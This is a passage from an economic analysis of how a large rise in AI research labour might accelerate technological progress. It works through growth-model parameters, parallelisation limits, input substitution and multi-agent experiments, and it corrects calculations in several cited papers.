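The difference probably comes from computing the path in yearly steps. If a program applies the workforce at the end of each year to the whole year, and updates the difficulty of finding ideas only once the year is over, it calculates 94 years of progress at 100% annual growth in effort. Slightly faster growth raises the result to a century.

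The same shortcut would explain another of their figures. In their conservative scenario of fivefold growth a year, they find that technology rises to around 50 times its initial level over the decade, which they equate with more than 300 years of normal progress. Solving the equation continuously gives 32.8 times the initial level, or 279 years.

The scenario begins at parity between AI and human researchers, so the published calculation might have started with twice the human research effort, but that does not close the gap. If the doubled total grows fivefold a year, technology rises 41-fold. But only the AI half would grow that fast, and with the human half growing at its usual 4%, the rise is again about 33-fold. Calculating in yearly steps with the workforce at the end of each year gives a 48.6-fold rise, or just over 310 years, which matches both published numbers. Using the workforce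 at the start of each year gives only about 29-fold. Yearly steps are a poor approximation here because research effort grows fivefold, and technology by more than half, within a single step.

These errors barely affect the paper's main conclusion. The estimate of three centuries falls to 279 years, and a ten-millionfold increase is still more than 3,000 times what a century of progress requires if research labour grows smoothly. Even a 10,000-fold increase, MacAskill and Moorhouse's stricter requirement, would bring 126 years of progress if research labour were the only input, although correcting the arithmetic uses up part of their allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment. But a thousandfold increase gives more than a century only if much of it comes early in the decade.

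### The case for a short explosion

Almeida and colleagues use equations of the same kind and conclude that an economic growth explosion is not imminent. In their main model, ordinary technology and AI algorithms each have an idea production function, and progress in either one makes researchers in the other more effective. They set β at 3.1 for ordinary technology and 0.4 for AI, taking the AI value from an estimate from semiconductors. They set λ at 0.8 for both. The researchers are people, whose numbers follow projections of the US population.

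In the simulation, growth in both kinds of knowledge surges and then slows. The surge is much stronger in AI and lasts around ten years. By the end of the century, ordinary technology is growing at 2.6% a year and AI at 9%. A second set of parameters gives a smaller surge that lasts longer. Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI could cause explosive growth only in the very short run, unless ideas become easier to find as knowledge accumulates.

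Growth settles down in this model because diminishing returns outweigh the feedback between the two fields. The product of the two β values is 1.24 and the product of the two λ values is 0.64. Growth would keep accelerating if the λ product were the larger one. Davidson and colleagues, whose model reaches a singularity within six years, also let higher output fund more research, which strengthens the feedback.

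A surge of around ten years is compatible with a century of progress in a decade. The disagreement is about how much research labour would increase. Almeida and colleagues exclude AI that could replace human researchers altogether because it "still only exists in the realms of science fiction", so they never simulate a thousandfold increase. That exclusion was easier to defend in January 2024 than it is after METR's measurements at Anthropic in 2026.

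*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises the sceptical case with a simpler formula. Long-run growth in ideas equals population growth divided by (β − a), where a is the share of research jobs that AI has automated. If β is 0.1, automating 10% of research is enough for growth to explode. If β is 3.1, even complete automation raises long-run growth by only about half. The formula gives the growth rate at which an economy eventually settles, but it leaves out the transition. The thousandfold increase in research labour did not change the long-run growth rate, yet it put technology 173 years ahead of its old path.

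MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a footnote that Almeida and colleagues' paper contains a calculation error, but they don't describe it. Checking the equations reveals at least two. When the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the paper reports that ordinary knowledge shrinks by 1.6% a year and AI knowledge by 5.2%. Its production functions can't give that result, because they multiply positive quantities and so can only add to knowledge. As the number of researchers fell, growth in knowledge would slow towards zero but never become negative.

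The other error is in a simpler model, in which AI reduces the overlap between researchers. In the constant-population case, the paper swaps the growth rates of AI and of ordinary knowledge from one line to the next, which inverts the final fraction. As printed, the result implies that ordinary knowledge grows faster when new ideas are harder to find.

Neither mistake affects the ten-year surge, because Almeida and colleagues obtained it by simulating the production functions directly. But the incorrect negative growth rates make their long-run outlook for a shrinking population too pessimistic.

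## Setting the two diminishing-returns parameters

Nobody has measured λ and β separately for a whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which fit the historical record. Many other pairs also fit, and some of them imply a transition that lasts decades longer.

### Why the historical record can't separate them

Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into a sum:

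log of the growth rate of A = constant + λ × log S − β × log A

To estimate both parameters from this equation, an economist needs periods in which research effort changed and technology didn't, or the reverse. The twentieth century had hardly any, because effort and technology rose together, effort at a fairly steady rate and technology at a nearly constant one.

Halving both parameters leaves the fit to history unchanged. Extra researchers then speed up progress less, but better technology also slows it less, so the two effects still cancel.

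Bloom and colleagues deal with this by assuming a value for λ and calculating the β that goes with it. Their measure of research effort divides spending on intellectual property, which includes software, music, books and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This measure has grown 4.3% a year since the 1930s, while TFP growth per unit of effort has fallen 5.1% a year, or 41-fold in total. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

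β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. In the final version of the paper, from 2020, Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.1 for the whole economy, with λ at 1. That corresponds to average TFP growth of about 1.65% a year, since 5.1 / 1.65 is 3.1.

If λ is 0.75 instead, overlap between researchers explains part of the fall. Effort growing 4.3% a year should then have raised the speed of progress by only 3.2% a year. Progress actually slowed by about 0.8% a year, so rising difficulty has to account for 4.0% a year, and 4.0 / 1.65 gives a β of 2.4. The same arithmetic works for any λ:

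β ≈ 0.5 + 2.6 × λ

For example, a λ of 0.5 gives a β of about 1.8. The calculation takes λ as an input, so the β of 2.4 is only as reliable as the λ of 0.75 used to calculate it.

### Results for chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity for particular technologies. It fell about 5% a year for seed yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In their data on individual firms, which they consider less reliable, it fell at more than 85% of firms, by about 10% a year on average.

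A rapid fall in research productivity is poor evidence that β is high. For computer chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, yet β is only 0.2, one of the lowest values in this literature. Each 1% improvement made the next one only slightly harder, but transistor density grew about 35% a year, so these small effects accumulated quickly. The industry could sustain that growth because it used more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period as at the start.

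The chip value of β, 0.2, doesn't fit the whole economy. With λ at 0.75 and research effort growing 4% a year, it implies that technology would have grown 15% a year, twelve times as fast as it did.

Part of the trouble is that β depends on the unit used to measure progress. A 35% increase in transistor density doesn't make the economy 35% more productive. If it raised output per unit of input by, say, 1%, β for chip research would be 6.8 by that measure instead of 0.2. An estimate for AI software has the same limitation, and a value for corn would be too high if corn research is unusually hard. Anyone borrowing a β can check that λ times the growth of research effort, divided by β, is close to the growth that actually happened.

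### The falling average ability of researchers

The calculations so far treat a researcher hired in 2010 as equal to one hired in 1960. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the expansion of research drew in less able researchers, and that economists have mistaken some of the resulting decline in average ability for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing research spending by average pay doesn't correct for this, because average pay falls with average ability and the result is still a headcount.

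They can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings:

1. They identify researchers in a survey of US college graduates that asks people what they mainly do at work, and use census data to extend the series back to 1960. Researchers rose from 0.6% of the labour force to 1.4% in 2017.
2. They follow people who change jobs. Researchers who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are weaker than its average member.
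3. They look at the spread of earnings. As the share of workers with degrees rose from about 10% to 37%, graduates' pay became much more unequal, as it would if the additional graduates were less able than the earlier ones.
4. They fit a model of how people choose college and careers to these patterns, and calculate how average ability must have changed.

In the model, researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. An updated version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2026) finds a fall of 52.6% by 2021. Nearly all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. But research became slightly more selective among graduates, because it employed a shrinking share of them.

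With λ at 1 and TFP growth at 1.5% a year, the correction lowers Ekerdt and Wu's β from 1.72 to 0.93. Both values are well below 3.1, mainly because their count of researchers grew 2.6% a year, while the spending-based measure behind the 3.1 estimate grew 4.3% a year over a longer period.

The paper converts the 49% decline into 0.86% a year by dividing 49% by 57 years without compounding. The correct rate is about 1.18%, which is also the rate needed to get a β of 0.93. The paper also says the number of researchers rose sixfold, which would be 3.1% a year, not 2.6%. With the sixfold rise, β falls from 2.1 to 1.3. The correction is still large, but it raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.6 instead of the reported 1.85.

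The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the spread of earnings among researchers and among graduates widened entirely through the selection of less able people. Pay can become more unequal for many other reasons. According to the sensitivity figures in the 2026 appendix, if a tenth of the widening in both groups had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would shrink from about 53% to about 45%.

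Other evidence also suggests that average researcher ability has fallen. Among inventors granted patents in the same year, those who started in the 2010s received about 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, though the newer inventors' inexperience could explain some of the gap. Young scientists and engineers in a US cohort surveyed from 1997 also had lower and more varied test scores than those in a cohort surveyed from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. A substantial decline in average ability seems likely to me even allowing for measurement error, but the exact figure of one half depends heavily on the model.

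The halving in Ekerdt and Wu (2025), slides for *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, applies to the overall decline in research productivity, not to duplication alone. The slides treat ability and duplication separately. Ability falls as the *share* of people in research rises and stops falling when the share levels off, whereas duplication depends on the *number* of researchers and continues for as long as that number grows. For instance, Bloom and colleagues measured an eightfold decline in research productivity between the 1960s and the 2000s. If ability halved over that period, duplication and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would account for the remaining fourfold decline.

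The distinction matters a great deal for AI because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first, so an AI workforce can grow a thousandfold without lowering average ability. An estimate for AI should therefore use the lower, corrected β. The correction does not change λ, but identical copies may well duplicate each other's work more than people do.

If researchers' ability fell 1.18% a year, effective research effort grew about 2.8% a year instead of 4%. With λ still at 0.75 and technology growth at 1.25%, β drops from 2.4 to 1.7. The rate of decline is an American estimate covering six decades, applied here to a century of world research, so 1.7 is better treated as a plausible low value than as a replacement for 2.4.

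Factors other than ability could also be responsible. The forum post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that researchers should rule out other explanations before concluding anything about ideas themselves. For example, if scientists spend more time on grant applications and paperwork than they used to, part of the measured β reflects how people organise research, and AI systems might avoid some of that work.

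### What sudden changes in researcher numbers reveal

A sudden influx of researchers offers a way to measure λ alone, because technology has had no time to advance and make ideas harder to find. If research effort and output are both known just before and just after, then:

λ = log(rise in output) / log(rise in effort)

The collapse of the Soviet Union produced an influx of this kind when more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. They were strong in some branches of mathematics and nearly absent from others, and had worked in relative isolation from the West. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2012) compares Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' to Americans whose work did not. Those with more overlap became less productive after 1992, and more of them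 moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the influx greatly increased total output.

Taken literally, the finding that more mathematicians produced about the same amount of mathematics implies a λ near zero. But the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew, so an American could lose a post or journal space to a Soviet rival even if their ideas didn't overlap. The study is therefore good evidence that adding researchers achieves little when the places for them stay fixed, but much weaker evidence about how far their ideas overlap. It also measures published papers, which are only distantly related to TFP.

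The arrival in the US of Jewish scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany had the opposite effect. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared US patenting in the fields of émigré chemists with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' fields, mostly because new inventors entered those fields rather than because existing inventors produced more.

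That finding rules out strong crowding out in this case, but we can't estimate λ from it without knowing how much research effort increased. λ would be 1 if the number of active inventors in these fields also rose 31%, but only 0.39 if it doubled. Some of the new inventors may also have left other fields, which would have reduced patenting there. And the émigrés brought knowledge that American chemists lacked, which is closer to a rise in A than in S.

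Ekerdt and Wu cite work by Michael Peters on the mass expulsions of Germans after the Second World War, whose results are equivalent to a β of 0.12. The other estimates they list, all from aggregate data, run from 2.6 to 20. A β of 0.12 is hard to accept for the world economy because, with λ at 1, population growth of 1% a year would produce technology growth of about 8% a year.

In both studies of scientists, the people joining the field were unusually talented, and their numbers were tiny compared with a thousandfold increase. Even with a perfect estimate of λ from such a case, we would have to extrapolate it to a range hundreds of times wider than the data. I think 0.5 to 1 is a reasonable range for λ, but the evidence for either end is thin.

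### The objection to measuring progress in percentages

A farm that raises its yield from 2 tonnes to 3 improves by 50%. If it later goes from 10 tonnes to 11, it gains the same extra tonne but improves by only 10%. Whether research became less productive in between depends on whether one measures gains in tonnes or in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on Bloom and colleagues' paper, accepts that progress is getting harder in percentage terms but questions why percentages should be the benchmark.

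Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording. They call their definition of an idea convenient and say a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Still, measuring progress in absolute steps instead of percentages doesn't remove the aggregate decline. Technology rose about 3.3-fold while percentage growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain per unit of effort fell about 12-fold. The objection is stronger for chips, because each researcher now adds far more transistors than in the 1970s. It is also stronger if Ekerdt and Wu are right, because measuring in absolute steps lowers β by 1, which would make their corrected value of 0.93 slightly negative. An equally able researcher would then add about as much to technology today as in 1960, and only percentage growth would have become harder.

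The dispute does not affect the length of the transition, because rewriting the equation in absolute steps changes the exponent but not the predicted path of technology.

Errors in measuring TFP also matter less than one might expect. Suppose technology has actually improved by 2.5% a year, twice the measured rate, because the statistics miss better medicines and new products. The β that fits history would then be half as large, but the product of β and the growth rate, which determines how long the transition lasts, would be unchanged. The gain in years of normal progress would also be unchanged, although each of those years would represent a bigger improvement.

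### Effects on the length and size of the transition

When growth is steady, λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of technology. Putting this into the formula for the final gain removes both parameters:

final lead in years of normal progress = ln(M) / growth rate of research effort

For a thousandfold increase and 4% annual growth, this gives 6.9 / 0.04, or the same 173 years as before. That is how long research effort growing 4% a year would take to rise a thousandfold, and a sudden thousandfold increase eventually brings the same extra progress as those years would have.

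The final lead therefore depends on how fast effective research effort grew in the past, which is uncertain. According to Ekerdt and Wu, the number of researchers in 18 rich countries only doubled between 1980 and 2010, or grew 2.3% a year. A thousandfold increase would equal about 300 years of growth at that rate. The figure excludes China, among other countries, so it probably understates the growth of world research.

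The duration does depend on the parameters. These are the results for a sudden thousandfold increase, with normal technology growth at 1.25% a year and research effort returning to its old growth rate afterwards:

| λ | β | Past growth of effort | Years above ten times normal growth | Years above twice normal growth | Normal progress in first decade, in years | Final lead, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
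| 1 | 3.2 | 4% | 2.6 | 17 | 155 | 173 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 4% | 3.3 | 23 | 138 | 173 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4% | 3.7 | 33 | 104 | 173 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 2.8% | 4.7 | 33 | 178 | 245 |

The top three rows have the same λ/β and therefore the same final lead, but growth stays above twice its normal rate for 17 to 33 years, depending on the row. The last row uses the correction for falling ability. Its β and duration are close to those in the row above, but its higher λ/β adds 72 years to the final lead.

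Combining a λ of 0.5 with the ability correction lowers β to about 1.1 and keeps growth above twice its normal rate for 47 years. With research labour as the only input, a fair range for this period is therefore about 17 to 47 years. The time spent above ten times the normal rate varies much less, because a low λ makes the initial burst smaller while a low β makes it last longer.

λ and β must be used as a matched pair. Bloom and colleagues' two pairs give almost the same final gain from a thousandfold increase in research labour. Technology ends up 9.3 times its old path with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, and 8.7 times with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Swapping the β values changes these gains to 17.8 times and 5.3 times, a more than threefold difference caused only by the mismatch.

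Almeida and colleagues, who expect only a short surge, make this error in their published work by combining a λ of 0.8 with a β of 3.1 for ordinary technology. The β that fits history at that λ is about 2.6. Ideas are therefore harder to find in their simulation than the historical record implies, which biases the result towards the modest growth they report.

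## How much research can usefully be done at once

The simplest model predicts that a sudden thousandfold rise in research labour would produce 62 years of normal progress in the first year. More than three years' worth would come in the first week, before anyone could have finished most experiments. The model sets no upper limit on how fast technology can advance, so with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, about 1.5 billion times today's research effort would double the world's technology level in ten minutes.

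These results apply λ far outside the conditions in which economists estimated it. US research effort took some eight decades to grow 23-fold, which left time to build laboratories, found journals and train people to work together. An exponent that fits such slow growth may not hold for a sudden thousandfold increase.

### A limit on useful effort

Trammell argues that the world can use only so much research effort at once. His example is a team of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so more engineers could contribute. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology.

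In his model, effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the capacity to use them together:

S = min(R, P)

R stands for raw research inputs. P, the parallelisation limit, is the most effort that researchers can divide up, carry out at the same time and recombine with present tools. When R is above P, extra researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

Trammell thinks research has usually been constrained more by the supply of raw inputs than by the limit on how much can usefully be done at once. If so, we can infer from past growth that this limit stayed above the amount of research people did, but not how far above.

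The table shows how much a limit could matter. Research labour rises a thousandfold overnight in every row, and the results are in years of normal progress. The starting limits are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Usable effort at the start, relative to today | Yearly growth of the limit | First year | First decade | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 62 | 138 | 173 |
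| 100 times | 4% | 22 | 83 | 115 |
| 30 times | 4% | 11 | 57 | 85 |
| 30 times | 20% | 12 | 74 | 173 |
| 30 times | 50% | 12 | 109 | 173 |

If useful research effort is limited at first to 30 times today's level, most of the first year's surge disappears, however fast the limit rises. The limit's growth rate matters more over the decade. If the limit rises 50% a year, the decade's progress is only about a fifth lower than it would be without a limit, and still amounts to more than a century's worth. If the limit rises 4% a year, more than half of the decade's progress is lost.

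For AI research, Trammell identifies two bottlenecks. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes faster chips or a similar advance. If a discovery needs ten two-week training runs, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before, it takes at least 20 weeks with any number of researchers. (Ord's "generation time", the time one round of AI improvement needs, is a related idea.)

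The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's plans, learn from each other's results, divide themselves among the promising directions and combine their findings.

No feasible number of chips would remove both bottlenecks by letting researchers try everything at once and keep the best result. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With today's technology, a device that merely stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

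### Three outcomes once AI does the research

The limit could also decide whether progress in AI feeds on itself. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell regards evidence of this kind as informative but incomplete, because the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. He describes three cases:

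1. It improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, and the explosion goes ahead as the standard model predicts.
2. It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, and the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

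A short calculation, in notation that is not Trammell's, shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose each 1% rise in the technology level raises the parallelisation limit by φ%. Once the limit is what holds research back, S rises in proportion to A^φ, and the idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφ − β)

Growth accelerates if φ is greater than β/λ and stays constant if the two are equal. If φ is smaller, growth fades after its initial burst, an outcome that Trammell's list leaves out. With the values for the whole economy, β/λ is 3.2, so a 1% improvement in technology would have to let the world use 3.2% more research at once to keep growth steady. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, β/λ is below 0.3. Nobody has estimated φ for AI research or for the economy as a whole.

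### A logarithmic response

Extra researchers might also become steadily less useful without ever becoming useless. The logarithmic variant in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Trammell, rests on this idea. AI researchers take the most easily divided tasks first, so the tasks left for later arrivals are harder to do in parallel. Eventually almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that have to happen in sequence. The equation is:

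growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

θ is a constant, and ideas do not get harder to find. A 1% rise in S speeds up progress by 1/ln(S) per cent. To make this 0.75% at today's level of effort, the two authors choose units in which ln(S) is now 1/0.75, or 4/3. An M-fold increase in effort then multiplies the speed of progress by:

(4/3 + ln M) / (4/3) = 1 + 0.75 × ln M

| Increase in research effort | Speed-up, power law with λ = 0.75 | Speed-up, logarithmic |
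|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 times | 32 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 times | 178 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 times | 31,600 | 11.4 |

The two equations predict nearly the same speed of progress when research effort doubles, but their predictions for a thousandfold increase differ by a factor of almost 30. In the logarithmic version, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.7 times today's speed, so after a thousandfold increase, another 1% of effort speeds up progress by only 0.12%.

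A sudden thousandfold increase in research labour would then produce about 63 years of normal progress in the first decade, or 35 if ideas also get harder to find at the usual rate, both well short of a century.

The logarithmic equation also has a serious flaw, which appears when it is run backwards. With research effort growing 4% a year, ln(S) was zero about 33 years ago, so the equation implies that technology stood still in the early 1990s and went backwards before that. Replacing ln(S) with ln(1 + S), and resetting the units so that today's response is still 0.75, keeps progress positive at every level of effort. A thousandfold increase then multiplies the rate of progress by about 11 instead of 6, and the first decade brings roughly 50 years of progress with β at 2.4. That is still far below the power law's 138 years, so the choice of curve matters more here than any plausible change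 in λ.

### Why AI researchers might be easier to use in large numbers

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and background information, and they can share code and experiment logs without first needing years of education. He thinks the switch from human to AI research could therefore bring a large one-off rise in the limit. The size of the rise is unknown, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could still reach the new limit.

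Sharing what copies learn later may be harder. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that copies of one model will collaborate better than people because any additional training can be applied to all of them. A commenter objects that training a model for one task subtly degrades its performance on others. If a million copies each train on a different speciality, it may be impossible to merge them into one model with all their skills.

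Research labour can also grow by making researchers faster, which creates less overlap than adding more of them. If AI researchers think v times as fast and there are n times as many of them, the speed-up is roughly v × n^λ for work that is pure thought. A thousandfold increase from ten times the speed and a hundred times the number gives a speed-up of 316, compared with 178 from numbers alone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode, already on sale, that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Faster thinking does not, however, shorten a drug trial or a training run.

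More able researchers are less affected by this problem because they need fewer attempts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI system could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a field of mathematics that is only five years old, and could master many fields at once. Trammell also expects AI systems to improve much faster than people can at judging which research to pursue.

AI research teams currently lack diversity because copies of a model share its biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since neural networks are easier to alter than brains. Mixing existing models already helps somewhat. In NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, teams of eight agents did best when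 they combined different models, although the experiments tested how well teams reach a conclusion, which is only a small part of research.

AI companies have a strong incentive to raise the limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to organise teams of agents and instead train models to cooperate. Agents that divide work well allow more of it to be done in parallel, so the limit may rise fastest in AI research.

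### What happens when more AI agents join in

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the run took 88 hours, plus 17 to write and check the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. For 10,000 agents, 88 hours is equivalent to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Two mathematicians working with Claude and Codex had spent about a year reaching similar results for two related systems of equations. But nobody has published a run with 1,000 agents on the same problem, so it is unknown how much the other 9,000 contributed.

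Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem comes closer to a comparison. Dozens of agents produced the first version in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then repeated the work, which Anthropic says took 30 hours, about nine times as fast. If "dozens" means between 24 and 96, the speedup implies a λ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The true value is probably lower, because the second team used a newer model. The task was also unusually easy to divide, since mathematicians had already proved the theorem and the agents were translating a known argument into computer-checkable form.

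The search for security flaws in software is also easy to divide among many workers. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects, with a separate agent judging whether each reported flaw was real and new. According to a Chinese summary of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, and agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated agents therefore used about a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half of their finds were in code that the independent agents had not been asked to search. In the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

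The coordinated agents gained mainly by finding more places to look. The world economy could gain in the same way, because researchers who are no longer useful on one problem can move to another. Experiments on a single problem may therefore underestimate how much research the world can usefully do at once, although the other problems may be less valuable.

Adding labour helps much less on problems that are hard to divide. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) varied the number of agents looking for gaps in existing research from one to seven, on ten tasks. The average quality score rose from 2.97 with one agent to 3.39 with three, then fell to 3.19 with seven. The best gap scored 4.10 with one agent and 4.00 with seven. Sevenfold labour that fails to improve the best idea is close to a λ of zero, although the paper takes these results as evidence that the system scales well. The design explains part of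 the result, because the agents had to agree on each gap, which filters ideas instead of generating them. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* also found, across several kinds of work, large gains on tasks that divide easily and sometimes losses on tasks that proceed in sequence.

The same agents can produce better results when they are better organised. *AReaL-RSI (2026)* had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs with 1.9 to 27.5% less delay than agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9% less than agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. Since 33.9% is more than the largest gain over independent agents, in at least one case sharing without roles must have led to at least about 10% more delay than working independently. Agents that read each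 other's results too early may all settle on the same approach.

Conflicting goals make coordination harder still. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that served different users but shared resources such as a budget. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Research agents working for rival companies and universities could face similar problems when they share laboratories.

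Even when agents divide the work well, someone has to check what they produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Automatic proof-checking reduces this work in mathematics, but most other fields have no equivalent.

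Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reads the evidence more pessimistically. He argues that extra agents mostly solve problems faster and do much less to make harder problems solvable. He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.1. But tokens are a poor measure of research labour, and a shortage of computing power can limit the number of experiments whatever the researchers do. Naam's charts also extrapolate from experiments with up to about 100 agents to a billion agents, a bigger leap than the one that makes the power law doubtful. His distinction between speed and difficulty is still useful, because the growth model assumes that a large enough team can eventually do anything a more capable one could.

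### The experiment that would settle more of this

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. He suggests using NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as efficiently as possible. Researchers could see at what size a group starts mostly repeating its own work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. He also suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT work without the ones that came before them. If they do, different teams could have found them at the same time, but if each depends on earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

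Over a fixed period, the larger group gets further and so runs into harder problems. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same target avoids this. If a hundred times as many agents reach it 32 times as fast, λ is 0.75 over that range, and if they reach it 4.5 times as fast, the logarithmic curve fits better.

Existing NanoGPT experiments vary the model instead of the number of agents. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and cut the number of steps needed to reach the target from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* summarises a later test of 18 models, in which the best result was 2,726 steps. Most of the leading models' gains came from known techniques. A test of team size would have to use one model throughout, or better models could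 hide the effect of larger teams. It would also need to record which earlier results each agent used, because shared discoveries may account for little of a team's continued improvement, as *GitSwarm (2026)* cautions.

Larger teams of agents need much more computing power. Prime Intellect's two agents used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, equivalent to some 40 chips running continuously for two weeks. A thousand times as many agents, each with the same computing power, would need about 42,000 chips over the same period.

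## Research inputs that do not multiply with labour

A thousandfold increase in research labour would not bring a thousand times as many particle accelerators, trial patients or chips. Research needs these as well as thinking, so if AI multiplies only the thinking, effective research effort, S, rises less than a thousandfold. How much less depends mainly on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments and equipment.

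### The same increase with ordinary equipment

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarce input limits the total. The standard formula for combining two inputs is:

S = [0.7 × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.3 × K^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

L is cognitive labour and K is everything else, both set to 1 today. The weights are the shares of research spending that go to each. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts labour's share at about two thirds in US and OECD data, so 0.7 is slightly generous. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose growth model the earlier sections use.)

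With σ at 1, the formula reduces to L^0.7 × K^0.3, and a thousand times the labour gives 1,000^0.7, or 126 times, the effort. With σ at 0.5, it becomes:

S = 1 / (0.7/L + 0.3/K)

A thousandfold increase in L makes the first term almost zero. Effort then rises 3.3-fold, close to the limit of 1/0.3 that no amount of labour can exceed.

The table shows how this affects the transition. In each row, labour rises a thousandfold overnight, and then labour and all other inputs grow 4% a year. λ and β stay at 0.75 and 2.4.

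| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research effort | Technology growth at the start | Years above ten times normal growth | Years above twice normal growth | Normal progress in first decade, in years | Final lead, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only input | 1,000 times | 222% | 3.3 | 23 | 138 | 173 |
| 1 | 126 times | 47% | 2.6 | 22 | 88 | 121 |
| 0.8 | 31 times | 16% | 0.9 | 20 | 57 | 86 |
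| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 3.1% | 0 | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 13 |

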